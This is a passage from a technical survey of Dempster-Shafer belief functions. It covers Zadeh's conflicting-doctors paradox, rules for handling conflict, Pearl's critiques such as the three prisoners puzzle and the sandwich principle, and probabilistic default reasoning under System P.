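Conditional probability gives the same answer under far weaker assumptions than Hunter's theorem requires. We can read each report as a set of probabilities given that doctor's finding. Since P(concussion | E₁) = 0, the probability of concussion together with both findings is 0, and the same is true of meningitis because P(meningitis | E₂) = 0. Only tumour is left, so if the two findings can occur together at all, P(tumour | E₁ and E₂) = 1. This argument doesn't assume independence or equal priors, and it doesn't use the figures 0.99 and 0.01.

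For example, suppose that 100 patients have the first finding, of whom 99 have meningitis and one has a tumour. Another 99 patients, all with concussion, have the second finding, and so does the patient with the tumour. Both doctors' figures are exactly right, and the only patient with both findings has a tumour.

Such a pair of reports should be rare, however. Only tumour patients have both findings, and they make up 1 per cent of patients with the first finding, so at most 1 per cent of doctor 1's meningitis reports can be paired with a concussion report from doctor 2. If such pairs were more common, at least one doctor's figures would be wrong.

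If we instead treat the reports as constraints on a single distribution, no distribution satisfies them, because P(meningitis) cannot be both 0.99 and 0. Zadeh's own test for whether evidence can be combined is close to this. *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a paper from the 1980s (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013), describes a table with a row for each individual and a column for each source. Each entry is the set of values that the source allows for that individual. Under this test, two sources are combinable only if some table fits both and the two entries in every row overlap. No table does this for the doctors, since doctor 1's column would contain "meningitis" in 99 per cent of its rows and doctor 2's would never contain it.

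The test excludes too much. Any two different probability distributions fail it, including those in one of Zadeh and Ralescu's own examples, where one source gives two answers probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and the other reverses them. Under this test, we also couldn't combine the two findings that gave liver disease probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, although the patients with both findings had a definite rate of liver disease. Yen replied to Zadeh's conjecture that the two sets of figures are conditional on different evidence, and that reply also applies here.

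### Sensitivity to small changes

The zeros matter so much that tiny changes to them transform the result. Suppose each doctor gives the other's favourite diagnosis a small probability d and takes it from their own favourite. Dempster's rule then gives

tumour = 0.0001 / [0.0001 + 2d(0.99 − d)]

| d | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.835 |
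| 0.0001 | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| 0.001 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.005 |

In the last row, the reports over meningitis, tumour and concussion are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). Moving one percentage point in each report reduces the combined value for tumour from 1 to about 0.005. Few doctors could say whether they mean a probability of 0 or of 1 in 10,000, but using 1 in 10,000 instead of 0 reduces that value from 1 to about a third.

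Probability theory is no less sensitive. Under the conditions of Hunter's theorem, Bayes' theorem gives the same figures in every row.

Sulc (2026), in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, measures this sensitivity by how fast a combined mass changes when one of the original masses changes. For two sources that concentrate equal masses on different possibilities, the largest rate of change under Dempster's rule grows as 1 / (1 − K). It is 1.33 at a conflict of 0.25 and about 5,000 at a conflict of 0.9998. In Zadeh's example, the combined mass on concussion initially rises 9,900 times as fast as doctor 1's mass on it (0.99 / 0.0001), so an error in the fifth decimal place of a report is enough to change the result noticeably.

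### The rule or the reports

Zadeh blamed the rescaling step, which he and Ralescu considered especially doubtful for probability distributions. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which presents a rival theory by Jean Dezert and Florentin Smarandache, objects that the answer is 1 for any two positive probabilities the doctors assign to a tumour.

That result seems less strange when the numbers are larger. If doctor 1 is evenly divided between meningitis and tumour, and doctor 2 between concussion and tumour, most people would infer a tumour by elimination. *An introduction to DSmT* also considers this case, and favours a rule that gives tumour only 1/4. Rejecting the inference here means rejecting elimination, since conditional probability also gives tumour a value of 1.

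*On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, by Albena Tchamova and Dezert, criticizes the rule for its "dictatorial power". A single source can indeed exclude a possibility permanently, however many others support it, but so can any source in probability theory whose evidence gives that possibility probability 0.

Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, tried to settle the matter with an electric circuit. Its three lamps, A, B and C, stand for meningitis, concussion and tumour, and its two sub-circuits stand for the doctors. The first sends 32.5 milliamps through A and 3.6 through C. The second sends 32.5 through B and 3.6 through C. In each sub-circuit, the lamps' shares of the current are about 0.9 and 0.1, which match the masses in one version of the example. With both sub-circuits on, a circuit simulator gave 32.5 milliamps through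 A, 32.5 through B and 6.9 through C, which are about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 of the total. Dezert and his colleagues conclude that Dempster's rule is inconsistent with the physical process.

The circuit adds currents, so the shares come out close to the average of the two reports. Given two independent findings that each made a diagnosis 0.8 probable, it would also return about 0.8, although the findings should reinforce each other. Tammet and colleagues explain that averaging is correct when the reports describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. Zadeh's doctors, however, describe the same patient. Nobody had claimed that Dempster's rule describes the addition of currents, so the experiment is not evidence against it.

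On the other side, Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the surprising result came from how Zadeh had modelled the situation. *DSmT*, another work on the rival theory, replies that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original unsolved. This is accurate, but it is a weak objection if the original numbers misrepresent what the doctors believe.

Daniel's *Several Notes on Belief Combination* distinguishes three cases. If both doctors are reliable and independent, 1 is the right answer, because a tumour is the only diagnosis on which they agree. If they are only partly reliable, that answer is unjustified. The doctors may also be good clinicians whose opinions someone has translated badly into masses. In an example of a better translation, the doctor who favours concussion gives it 0.89, gives tumour 0.01 and leaves 0.10 on the frame. The other gives meningitis 0.80, tumour 0.01 and "meningitis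 or tumour" 0.05, and leaves 0.14 on the frame. Dempster's rule then gives concussion 0.55, meningitis 0.35 and tumour 0.013. The conflict is still 0.77, but few people would find this result absurd.

Xu and colleagues also defend Dempster's rule, saying that it and Bayes' theorem both assume fully reliable evidence, so a diagnosis that one source excludes must stay excluded. *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) likewise traces counter-intuitive results to violations of the rule's assumptions about the sources. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, argues that nearly every state of belief should leave some mass on the whole frame. Even for a coin toss, assigning 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails assumes a perfectly balanced coin, which does not exist.

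The defenders are right that if the zeros in the reports are literally true, the patient has a tumour. But the critics have found a practical danger, because people write 0 when they mean "I didn't consider it", and the rule's final figures don't reveal this. Tammet and colleagues describe a simulation of the rule for a yes-or-no question that makes this danger plain. It draws at random what each source's evidence establishes, and draws again whenever the two sources contradict each other. For Zadeh's doctors, it would discard 9,999 draws in 10,000 on average. Anyone who saw that would suspect the reports before accepting the diagnosis.

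### Discounting the sources

Shafer's reply to Zadeh was that experts are seldom perfectly reliable, and that we should discount their reports before combining them. If r is the chance that a source is unreliable, discounting replaces m with

m′(A) = (1 − r) × m(A), for every A other than the frame Θ

m′(Θ) = (1 − r) × m(Θ) + r

Allowing each doctor a 1 per cent chance of error (r = 0.01) removes the paradox. Each doctor then assigns 0.9801 to their favourite diagnosis, 0.0099 to tumour and 0.01 to the frame. Before rescaling, the combined masses are 0.009801 for meningitis, 0.009801 for concussion, 0.000296 for tumour and 0.0001 for the frame. After rescaling, meningitis and concussion have 0.49 each, tumour has about 0.015 and the frame has 0.005.

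Cohen (2013), in a paper from 1985, thinks discounting is too easy a solution. Discounting one source by 1 per cent and the other by 2 per cent gives their favoured hypotheses support of 0.656 and 0.325, so a one-point difference in reliability gives one hypothesis about twice the support of the other. Discounts of 29 and 30 per cent would give about 0.42 and 0.40, which Cohen thinks more sensible. But Shafer's method requires us to judge reliability as if we had not seen the reports. Cohen objects that people naturally take severe disagreement as a sign that a source is less reliable than they had thought.

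Rescaling already does some of this. Before we see the reports, the probability that both doctors are reliable is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. Only a fraction 0.0001 of that is compatible with their disagreement, which leaves 0.000098. The probability that exactly one doctor is reliable stays at 0.0198, and the probability that neither is stays at 0.0001. After rescaling, the probability that both are reliable drops from 0.98 to 0.005, and each doctor's reliability from 0.99 to 0.50. With discounts of 1 and 2 per cent, the reliabilities drop to 0.67 and 0.33, because a source that errs half as often is about twice as likely to be the one that is right.

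So the rule uses the conflict as evidence about the sources. Cohen's figures of 0.656 and 0.325 are correct if the error rates are 1 and 2 per cent. His worry about sensitivity still applies, because nobody knows such rates that precisely. Cohen's system treats reliability as an assumption that can be revised when the conflict is large enough.

Critics from both camps reject discounting. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* calls it an ad hoc repair when people apply it only after seeing a bad result, and denies that it can solve every problem in advance. Xu and colleagues object that Shafer's method puts the discounted mass on the frame, where it mixes with any mass that a reliable source put there because its evidence was uninformative. Their evidential reasoning rule keeps the two masses separate, which they consider necessary for a probabilistic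 interpretation.

### Other ways of treating conflict

Another response is to keep the reports as they are and change what happens to the conflicting mass of 0.9999. Doctor 1 gives concussion a plausibility of 0, and doctor 2 does the same for meningitis. A rule that preserves both zeros and puts no mass on the empty set must assign all the mass to tumour. To avoid this result, a rule must either put mass on the empty set or allow an excluded diagnosis to become possible again.

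Smets's unnormalised rule puts the conflicting mass on the empty set, while Yager's rule moves it to the whole frame. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's rule assigns each conflicting product to the union of the two sets, so the 0.9801 from "meningitis" and "concussion" goes to "meningitis or concussion". The PCR6 rule, from Dezert and Smarandache's theory, returns each conflicting product to the two sets it came from, in proportion to their masses. The table shows the belief and plausibility of each diagnosis, or a single number where they are equal.

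| Treatment | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Discounting by 1%, then Dempster | 0.490 to 0.495 | 0.490 to 0.495 | 0.015 to 0.020 |
| Unnormalised | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Yager | 0 to 0.9999 | 0 to 0.9999 | 0.0001 to 1 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 to 0.99 | 0 to 0.99 | 0.0001 to 0.0199 |
| PCR6 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 |

The unnormalised rule keeps the conflict visible but does not allow a useful comparison of the three diagnoses. In Smets's theory, computing probabilities for a decision starts with rescaling the masses on non-empty sets, as Denœux's formulas show. This makes the probability of a tumour 1 again, so the unnormalised rule only postpones the problem.

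Yager's rule leaves each diagnosis with an interval of nearly 0 to 1, so almost nothing can be concluded from it. Even the doctors' agreement that a tumour is unlikely is lost. But its results are stable, as Sulc proves that the rate of change that reached about 5,000 under Dempster's rule never exceeds 1 under Yager's.

Dubois and Prade's rule supports "meningitis or concussion" to degree 0.98 and gives tumour a plausibility of only 0.02, which is probably what most people want from the example. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* calls this result more informative than Yager's or Smets's. However, the rule has to assume that when two sources contradict each other, one of them is still right.

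Yager's rule and Dubois and Prade's rule are also not associative, so their results can depend on how the evidence is grouped. Suppose a third doctor gives the same report as doctor 1, from independent evidence. If we combine the two conflicting reports first and then add the third, Yager's rule gives meningitis a belief of 0.99. If we combine the two agreeing reports first and then add doctor 2's, it gives meningitis 0. Dubois and Prade's rule gives 0.98 in the first order and 0 in the second. In the first order, both rules have already turned the conflict into ignorance when we add the third report, so almost nothing contradicts that report. Dempster's rule and the unnormalised rule give the same answer in either order.

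Denœux notes that most alternatives to Dempster's rule have this defect. He recommends one that doesn't, the disjunctive rule, for conflicts that arise because some sources are unreliable. This rule assigns every product of masses, conflicting or not, to the union of the two sets, and assumes only that at least one source is reliable. For Zadeh's doctors, it gives the same result as Dubois and Prade's rule. But it also weakens evidence that agrees. Two independent findings that support A to degrees 0.6 and 0.5 give A a combined support of 0.8 under Dempster's rule but only 0.3 under the disjunctive rule, since either source might be unreliable.

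PCR6 gives tumour 0.0003, less than either doctor gave it. Daniel criticises a rule by Koichi Yamada, which produces nearly the same figures, for the same reason. The result is odd because tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors allow, yet combining their evidence makes it less likely than either thought. Someone who finds Dempster's answer counter-intuitive has reason to find this one counter-intuitive too. Daniel recommends asking why the sources disagree before choosing a rule, and adds that low conflict doesn't guarantee a sound result, since dependent or unreliable sources can agree.

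A recent attempt to avoid the paradox uses possibility theory, which gives each diagnosis a degree of possibility and combines two sources by taking the lower of their two degrees. Bychkova, Bychkov and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox*, report that this leaves meningitis and concussion fully possible and tumour at 0.01, but these figures do not follow from their formula. Doctor 2 gives meningitis a possibility of 0 and doctor 1 gives concussion a possibility of 0, so both diagnoses get a combined degree of 0, and tumour, at 0.01, is again the only one left.

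## Whether degrees of belief and accepted conclusions can be lost

New evidence can lower a degree of belief in both theories, so a reasoner who accepts whatever is probable enough may have to withdraw a conclusion. New premises, however, never widen the ranges that follow from probabilistic entailment. The two theories differ on reasoning by cases. A belief function, unlike a probability, can lead you to accept a conclusion whichever way a question is answered, yet not to accept it before you hear the answer.

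### How a degree of belief falls

Suppose one piece of evidence supports A to degree 0.8, and an independent piece supports not-A to degree 0.9. Each assigns its remaining mass to the whole frame.

| | Not-A (0.9) | Θ (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **A (0.8)** | conflict: 0.72 | A: 0.08 |
| **Θ (0.2)** | not-A: 0.18 | Θ: 0.02 |

Dempster's rule discards the 0.72 of conflicting mass and divides the remaining masses by 0.28. Belief in A drops from 0.8 to 0.08 / 0.28 ≈ 0.29, and belief in not-A is 0.64.

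Pearl's translation of support into likelihood ratios provides a probabilistic parallel, turning support of degree p into a ratio of 1 / (1 − p). The evidence for A multiplies the odds of A by 5, and the evidence against it divides them by 10. From a prior of 1/2, the probability of A rises to 0.83 and then drops to 0.33, which lies between A's belief of 0.29 and its plausibility of 0.36.

### Belief as the probability of a proof

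These figures seem to contradict Pearl's description of belief functions as a randomized form of monotonic logic. He meant that a belief function can be read as a collection of logical theories, each with its own axioms and probability. Each focal element corresponds to one theory, and its mass is that theory's probability. Bel(A) is the total probability of the theories that entail A. In the example, the evidence for A gives probability 0.8 to a theory whose only axiom is A, and 0.2 to a theory with no axioms.

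To combine two bodies of evidence, we take one theory from each, pool their axioms and multiply their probabilities. Some pooled theories are contradictory, like the one with both A and not-A as axioms. Dempster's rule excludes these, so the combined belief in A is the probability that the evidence proves A, given that the evidence is not contradictory.

Inside each theory, reasoning is classical, and adding axioms never removes a theorem. A contradictory theory even entails every sentence. This gives a quantity that cannot fall. Let b(A) be the total mass on subsets of A, counting the empty set, which Smets writes as Bel(A) + m(∅). If we combine m₁ and m₂ without discarding anything,

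b₁₂(A) = the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C inside A

If B lies inside A, then so does B ∩ C for every C, so the sum includes every product in which B lies inside A. Since the masses m₂(C) add up to 1, those products alone add up to b₁(A), so b₁₂(A) ≥ b₁(A). In the example, b(A) is 0.8 before the contrary evidence arrives and stays at 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8 afterwards.

So the evidence never loses a proof of A. Belief falls because Dempster's rule stops counting the contradictory theories, which prove A only because they prove everything. If neither source had mass on the empty set,

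Bel₁₂(A) = [b₁₂(A) − K] / (1 − K) ≥ [Bel₁(A) − K] / (1 − K)

Without conflict, belief cannot fall, and moderate conflict cannot lower a strong belief very far. For example, a belief of 0.95 stays above 0.92 when the conflict is 0.3. In our example, belief in A drops to the bound. Discarding the contradictions reduces it from 0.8 to 0.08, and the division then raises it to 0.29. Smets's unnormalised version omits only the division, so belief in A stays at 0.08.

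Conditional probability loses ground in the same way, because

P(A | E) = [P(A or not-E) − P(not-E)] / [1 − P(not-E)]

The probability of "A or not-E" is never lower than that of A, so any drop comes from removing the worlds where E is false. Pearl's complaint was that a theory built from classical proofs has nothing like a conditional probability for expressing a rule that holds only in a certain context. His phrase did not mean that degrees of belief cannot fall, which would be false of both belief functions and probabilities.

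Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Logics and Probabilistic Networks*, describe a framework called probabilistic argumentation that has the same structure. Some of its sentences have probabilities, and a scenario settles which of these are true. A scenario is an argument for a hypothesis if it entails the hypothesis when added to the premises. Scenarios that contradict the premises count as arguments for everything, so the formula for the degree of support subtracts them:

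support = [P(arguments) − P(contradictory scenarios)] / [1 − P(contradictory scenarios)]

In one example, the hypothesis follows if a₁ and a₂ are both true, or if a₃ is true. These assumptions are independent and have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5, so the arguments for the hypothesis have a total probability of 1 − 0.86 × 0.5 = 0.57. Adding the premise that the hypothesis is false if a₄ is true, where a₄ has probability 0.1, leaves this total unchanged but makes scenarios with a combined probability of 0.057 contradictory. Excluding them lowers the support to 0.513 / 0.943 ≈ 0.54, even though each scenario still entails everything it did before. The degree of support is an ordinary conditional probability if every sentence has a probability, and the framework reduces to classical entailment if none has.

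### Doubts about the provability reading

Pearl's reading also raises the question of when we can assume that the evidence is not contradictory. The assumption is reasonable for Shafer's coded messages, which come from a truthful source. Pearl contrasts this with a construction project in which resources may become unavailable, and the builders ask how likely they are to have to change the design. A contradiction here means that no schedule meets all the constraints, which can happen, so it would be a mistake to discard contradictory combinations.

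Pearl noticed that such examples tend to justify only half of the theory. When people plan, they may want the probability that something is unavoidable, but they cannot assume consistency. When they diagnose a fault, as in his circuit example, they can assume consistency but seldom want the probability of a proof. The only case he found that justifies both halves is looking back on a finished project and asking how likely it was that a decision had been forced.

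Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, is uneasy with the talk of proof. In his example, Betty reports that a tree has fallen on his car, and she belongs to a group of witnesses who are reliable 90 per cent of the time. Her report gives him a belief of 0.9 that the tree fell. But if he listened to such witnesses all his life, they would not prove nine times in ten that a tree had fallen on his car, since they would mostly talk about other things. Pearl, in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, answers that the proof in question always starts from what Betty actually said. Pearl's answer seems right, and the disagreement does not change any number.

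Smets objects, more technically, that if learning B meant learning that B is provable, the new belief in A would be Bel(A and B) / Bel(B), which is not Dempster conditioning. In the murder case, this formula would divide by 0 because nothing in the testimony proved Phil innocent. Dempster conditioning instead adds "Phil is innocent" to every theory as an axiom, so the theory that the killer is Phil or Tom then implies that it is Tom. The provability reading remains tenable as long as new information adds axioms and does not merely select among the existing theories.

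Lowering a belief also differs from withdrawing the assumption behind it. Dempster's rule keeps both reports at their original strength and, on its own, never withdraws an assumption. Cohen's system can withdraw assumptions. It measures conflict as twice the smaller of Bel(A) and Bel(not-A), which is 0.57 in our example, and revises assumptions about reliability when the conflict is large enough. It can also revise the assumption that two sources are independent.

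### Accepting what is probable enough

Suppose you accept a sentence when your degree of belief in it is at least t, for some threshold t below 1. With t = 0.75, you accept A after the evidence for it and withdraw A after the evidence against it, whether you use the beliefs, which fall from 0.8 to 0.29, or the probabilities, which fall from 0.83 to 0.33. If t were 1, you would never have to withdraw anything, because certainty is permanent in both theories.

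Both theories also let you accept two sentences without accepting their conjunction. In the hundred-ticket lottery, with a threshold of 0.9, you accept for each ticket that it will lose, but you don't accept that they all will. Belief functions give the same result, with a mass of 1/100 on each ticket. The related preface paradox concerns an author who believes every statement in a book and also believes that the book contains a mistake. Makinson's *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* concludes that combining conclusions is unreliable in such contexts, even for methods of inference that don't use numbers.

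In *The Quantitative/Qualitative Watershed for Rules of Uncertain Inference*, Hawthorne and Makinson look for the conditions that separate rules sound for probabilities from rules sound for qualitative methods. Some of these conditions, which they name after the lottery and the preface, depend on the acceptance threshold t. By Adams and Levine's theorem, accepted sentences can be jointly inconsistent only if there are at least 1 / (1 − t) of them. A contradiction therefore requires at least ten accepted sentences when t = 0.9, and at least a hundred when t = 0.99. The theorem also holds for belief functions.

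### The Three Prisoners

Pearl uses an old puzzle about three prisoners to show what is wrong with Dempster conditioning. One of the three will die, each with probability 1/3. Prisoner 1 asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will go free. The jailer must name prisoner 3 if prisoner 2 will die, and prisoner 2 if prisoner 3 will die. If prisoner 1 will die, the jailer can name either, and nobody knows how he would choose.

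Let A₁ be the sentence that prisoner 1 will die. A belief function can leave the jailer's choice open by putting mass on a pair of possibilities.

| Focal element | Mass | If the jailer names 2 | If the jailer names 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dies, and the jailer names 2 or 3 | 1/3 | 1 dies | 1 dies |
| 2 dies, and the jailer names 3 | 1/3 | discarded | 2 dies |
| 3 dies, and the jailer names 2 | 1/3 | 3 dies | discarded |

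Whichever name the jailer gives, a total mass of 2/3 remains and half of it supports A₁, so Bel(A₁) rises from 1/3 to 1/2. With t = 0.4, prisoner 1 does not yet accept that he is going to die, although he knows that an answer is coming. He will accept it as soon as he hears either name.

Conditional probability cannot behave like this. If B has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, then

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not-B) × P(not-B)

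This is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities. If both are at least t, so is P(A). If B has probability 0 or 1, only one of the two cases is possible, and P(A) equals the conditional probability in that case.

Let q be the probability that the jailer names prisoner 2 if prisoner 1 is going to die. Then P(A₁) is q / (1 + q) after he names prisoner 2, and (1 − q) / (2 − q) after he names prisoner 3.

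| Jailer's preference | A₁ if he names 2 | A₁ if he names 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Names 3 whenever he can (q = 0) | 0 | 1/2 |
| No preference (q = 1/2) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Names 2 whenever he can (q = 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Dempster conditioning | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each 1/2 that Dempster conditioning gives is correct for some jailer, but no jailer makes both correct. The rule also gives an exact figure when q is completely unknown. Belief and plausibility are both 1/2 after the answer, although the probability could be anything from 0 to 1/2.

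Smets accepts the rise to 1/2, as do Dubois and Prade, who argue that the prisoner started with three equally likely possibilities and now has two. Pearl argues in his rejoinder that the two are no longer equally likely, since the jailer could have named prisoner 3 and did not. He imagines a thousand jailers who don't know about each other and all name prisoner 2. Almost anyone would conclude that they could not name prisoner 3 because he is the one who will die. If the jailers choose at random when they have a choice, ten of them reduce prisoner 1's probability of dying to 1/1025, while the belief function gives 1/2 for any number of jailers.

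Shafer points out that a careless probabilist makes the same mistake. If prisoner 1 conditions on "prisoner 2 will go free", instead of on the fact that the jailer named prisoner 2, the probability of A₁ is 1/2. Conditioning on "prisoner 3 will go free" also gives 1/2. This does not contradict the proof above, because the two cases overlap when prisoner 1 dies and both of the others go free. Probability therefore guarantees reasoning by cases only when the cases exclude each other.

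For Shafer, the puzzle shows that we need to know how the jailer chooses what to reveal. A probabilist who has no evidence about this has no good argument. Dempster's rule also requires that no systematic bias affect how the items of evidence interact. The jailer introduces such a bias by never naming prisoner 1, so Shafer would not apply the rule here. He also distinguishes permanent links between evidence and conclusion, which hold on every repetition, as when a random draw decides who dies, from links that a particular message creates, as with Betty. In his view, Dempster's rule is inappropriate when more than one of the belief functions rests on a permanent link.

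Pearl finds this distinction hard to apply. Suppose the three figures of 1/3 came from three equally incriminating pieces of evidence rather than a random draw. The link might then count as temporary, which would permit Dempster's rule, and the rule would again give 1/2. Shafer's restriction keeps the theory from giving a bad answer, but it leaves the prisoner with no answer, whereas the set of distributions gives him a range from 0 to 1/2.

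### The sandwich principle

Pearl's general complaint is that belief functions violate what he calls the sandwich principle, which requires your present degree of belief in A to lie between the degree you would have assuming B and the degree you would have assuming not-B. In his example, Mary has made a sandwich with either ham or turkey, and she will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter has no idea, so he tosses a fair coin and guesses ham on heads and turkey on tails.

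Heads puts a mass of 0.5 on the set "ham and Paul wins, or turkey and Paul loses". Tails puts 0.5 on "turkey and Paul wins, or ham and Paul loses". Neither set guarantees that Paul wins, so his belief in winning is 0. Learning the filling raises that belief to 0.5 whichever filling it is, because heads guarantees a win with ham and tails guarantees a win with turkey. Paul sensibly objects that if he has a 50 per cent chance with either filling, he already has a 50 per cent chance now.

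There is no conflict in this example, so rescaling does not cause the problem. Classical logic allows reasoning by cases within a single theory, so a theory that proves Paul wins when we add "ham", and also when we add "turkey", already proves that he wins. But here the proof comes from a different theory in each case, heads for ham and tails for turkey. Adding up the probabilities of proofs does not keep track of which theory each proof came from.

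The problem is not limited to thresholds of 1/2 or less. Suppose Mary will also pay Paul, whatever Peter guesses, if an independent random draw with a 40 per cent chance of success comes up. Paul's belief that he will be paid is 0.4, but it becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 once he knows the filling. With t = 0.6 he would accept the conclusion in each case and reject it overall. The gap does have a limit:

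1 − Bel(A) ≤ [1 − Bel(A | B)] + [1 − Bel(A | not-B)]

The left side is the plausibility of not-A, which is at most the plausibility of "not-A and B" plus that of "not-A and not-B". Conditioning on B divides the plausibility of "not-A and B" by Pl(B), which never decreases it, and likewise for not-B. So if belief in A is 0.99 given B and 0.99 given not-B, it is at least 0.98 unconditionally. Reasoning by cases fails badly only when the threshold is well below 1.

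Pearl cares about the principle because of its consequences for action. According to Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, someone who would choose the same action whatever an experiment shows should choose it without running the experiment. A prisoner who tries to escape when his belief in A₁ reaches 0.4 would wait until he had questioned the jailer, then try to escape whatever the jailer answered. Such a person would also pay for information that could not affect his choice.

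Smets replies with an example about three potential killers. Each independently picks a gun with probability 0.2 or a knife with probability 0.8, and someone will choose one of the three in a way you know nothing about. Your belief that the killer will use a gun is 0.2³ = 0.008, since a gun is guaranteed only if all three pick one, but it becomes 0.2 once you know who the killer is. Smets defends the 0.008 on the grounds that the person choosing might prefer knives and might see the weapons first. Pearl then asks what happens if you know that the killer is chosen before the weapons are picked, and sees no way to include this information in the belief function.

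Smets is right that the probability of a gun is 0.008 if the chooser sees the weapons and avoids guns. But with such a chooser, learning the killer's identity would not generally raise that probability to 0.2. If the choice has nothing to do with the weapons, the probability is 0.2 both before and after the killer is identified. As with the jailer, the belief function's two values rest on incompatible assumptions.

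Other defenders, including Wilson and Ruspini, pointed out that lower bounds on probability also violate the sandwich principle. In the prisoners' puzzle, the lowest possible probability of A₁ is 1/3 before the answer and 0 after either answer. But this violation is in the other direction, and Pearl notes that the overall lower bound is never below both of the conditional ones. So if someone accepts any conclusion whose lower bound is at least t, a conclusion they accept in each case is one they also accept overall.

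Smets's best defence is that he bases decisions on betting probabilities rather than beliefs, splitting each mass equally among the possibilities it covers. Paul's betting probability of winning is 0.5 both before and after he learns the filling, so he has no reason to pay for the information. This fully answers the sandwich example but not the prisoner example, where the prisoner's betting probability still rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the jailer answers. The defenders also need Shafer's restriction to deal with that case.

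Shafer agrees that if belief will rise whether we learn B or not-B, it is odd that it is not higher already. But he thinks this matters only when we know in advance that we will learn one or the other. Much everyday information arrives without this advance knowledge, and then what we would have believed had we learned the opposite matters less. *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* makes the related point that Pearl's argument is correct under its assumptions but weaker if the meaning of a degree of belief may depend on the process that produced it. These replies narrow the objection but do not remove it, because we do know the possible answers in advance in the cases of the jailer's answer and Mary's filling.

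### When a measure supports default reasoning

A threshold can also make you withdraw one conclusion when you learn that another is true. Suppose "A and B" has probability 0.2, "only A" has 0.4 and "only B" has 0.4. With a threshold just above 1/2, you accept A and B separately, since each has probability 0.6. If you then learn that B is true, the probability of A drops to 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3, so you no longer accept A.

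Friedman and Halpern use this example in *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning* to show that probabilities in general do not obey System P, the standard set of rules for reasoning with defaults. The example violates the rule that lets you combine two conclusions. It also violates cautious monotonicity, the rule that learning something you already concluded should not make you give up another conclusion. The loss is smaller at higher thresholds. If A and B both have probability at least t, then P(A | B) is at least 2 − 1/t, which is 1/3 for t = 0.6 and just under 0.99 for t = 0.99. The same bound holds for belief functions.

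Friedman and Halpern ask exactly which measures of uncertainty obey System P. They consider any ranking of sets of worlds that never places a set below one of its subsets, including rankings that leave some sets incomparable. Probabilities and belief functions both give such rankings. A default "if A, normally B" holds when "A and B" ranks above "A and not-B", or when A has the lowest possible rank. When the ranking comes from a probability and P(A) is above 0, this means that P(B | A) is more than 1/2.

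They prove that the rules of System P are sound for a class of such measures if and only if every measure in it satisfies two conditions. One is that joining two sets of the lowest rank gives another set of the lowest rank. The more important one concerns any three sets X, Y and Z that have no worlds in common:

If "X or Y" ranks above Z, and "X or Z" ranks above Y, then X ranks above "Y or Z".

In the example, let X be "A and B", Y be "only A" and Z be "only B". Then "X or Y" is more probable than Z (0.6 against 0.4) and "X or Z" is more probable than Y (0.6 against 0.4), but X is less probable than "Y or Z" (0.2 against 0.8). Every probability distribution is also a belief function, so belief functions do not satisfy the condition in general.

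Some ordinary distributions do satisfy the condition. Suppose three worlds have probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, so that each is more probable than all the less probable ones together. If two sets share no worlds, the one that contains the most probable world in either set then outranks the other. Now take the most probable world in X, Y and Z. If "X or Y" outranks Z, that world is not in Z, and if "X or Z" outranks Y, it is not in Y. It must therefore be in X, so X outranks "Y or Z". Small exceptions can then never be more probable together than the normal case, as they are in the lottery. Friedman and Halpern show that conditional probabilities that tend to 1 also satisfy the condition.

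## Conditional probabilities close to 1 as a logic of defaults

In the 1960s and 1970s, Ernest Adams, of Adams and Levine's theorem, worked out the logic of conditional probabilities that tend to 1. Pearl later used this logic, under the name epsilon semantics, to interpret rules with exceptions.

### Entailment in the limit

Adams reads "if A, normally B" as the statement that P(B | A) is close to 1, without saying how close. Gilio's *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P* gives Adams's definition of entailment. A set of defaults entails another default if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that any distribution that gives each premise a probability of at least 1 − δ gives the conclusion at least 1 − ε. For example, if the conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.999, some threshold for the premises, perhaps 0.9999, must guarantee it, and the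 same must hold for any other requirement below 1. The definition covers only distributions that give every antecedent a positive probability.

The definition applies to consistent sets of defaults, those whose probabilities can all be arbitrarily close to 1 at once. Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl, in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, describe a test for consistency that needs no numbers. A set of rules tolerates a rule if some world makes the rule's antecedent and consequent both true without breaking any rule in the set. The set is consistent exactly when each of its non-empty subsets tolerates at least one of its own members. The penguin rules pass this test. Any subset containing "birds normally fly" tolerates that rule, because a flying bird that isn't a penguin fits it and breaks none of the others. If a subset leaves that rule out, a flightless penguin that is a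 bird fits every rule in it.

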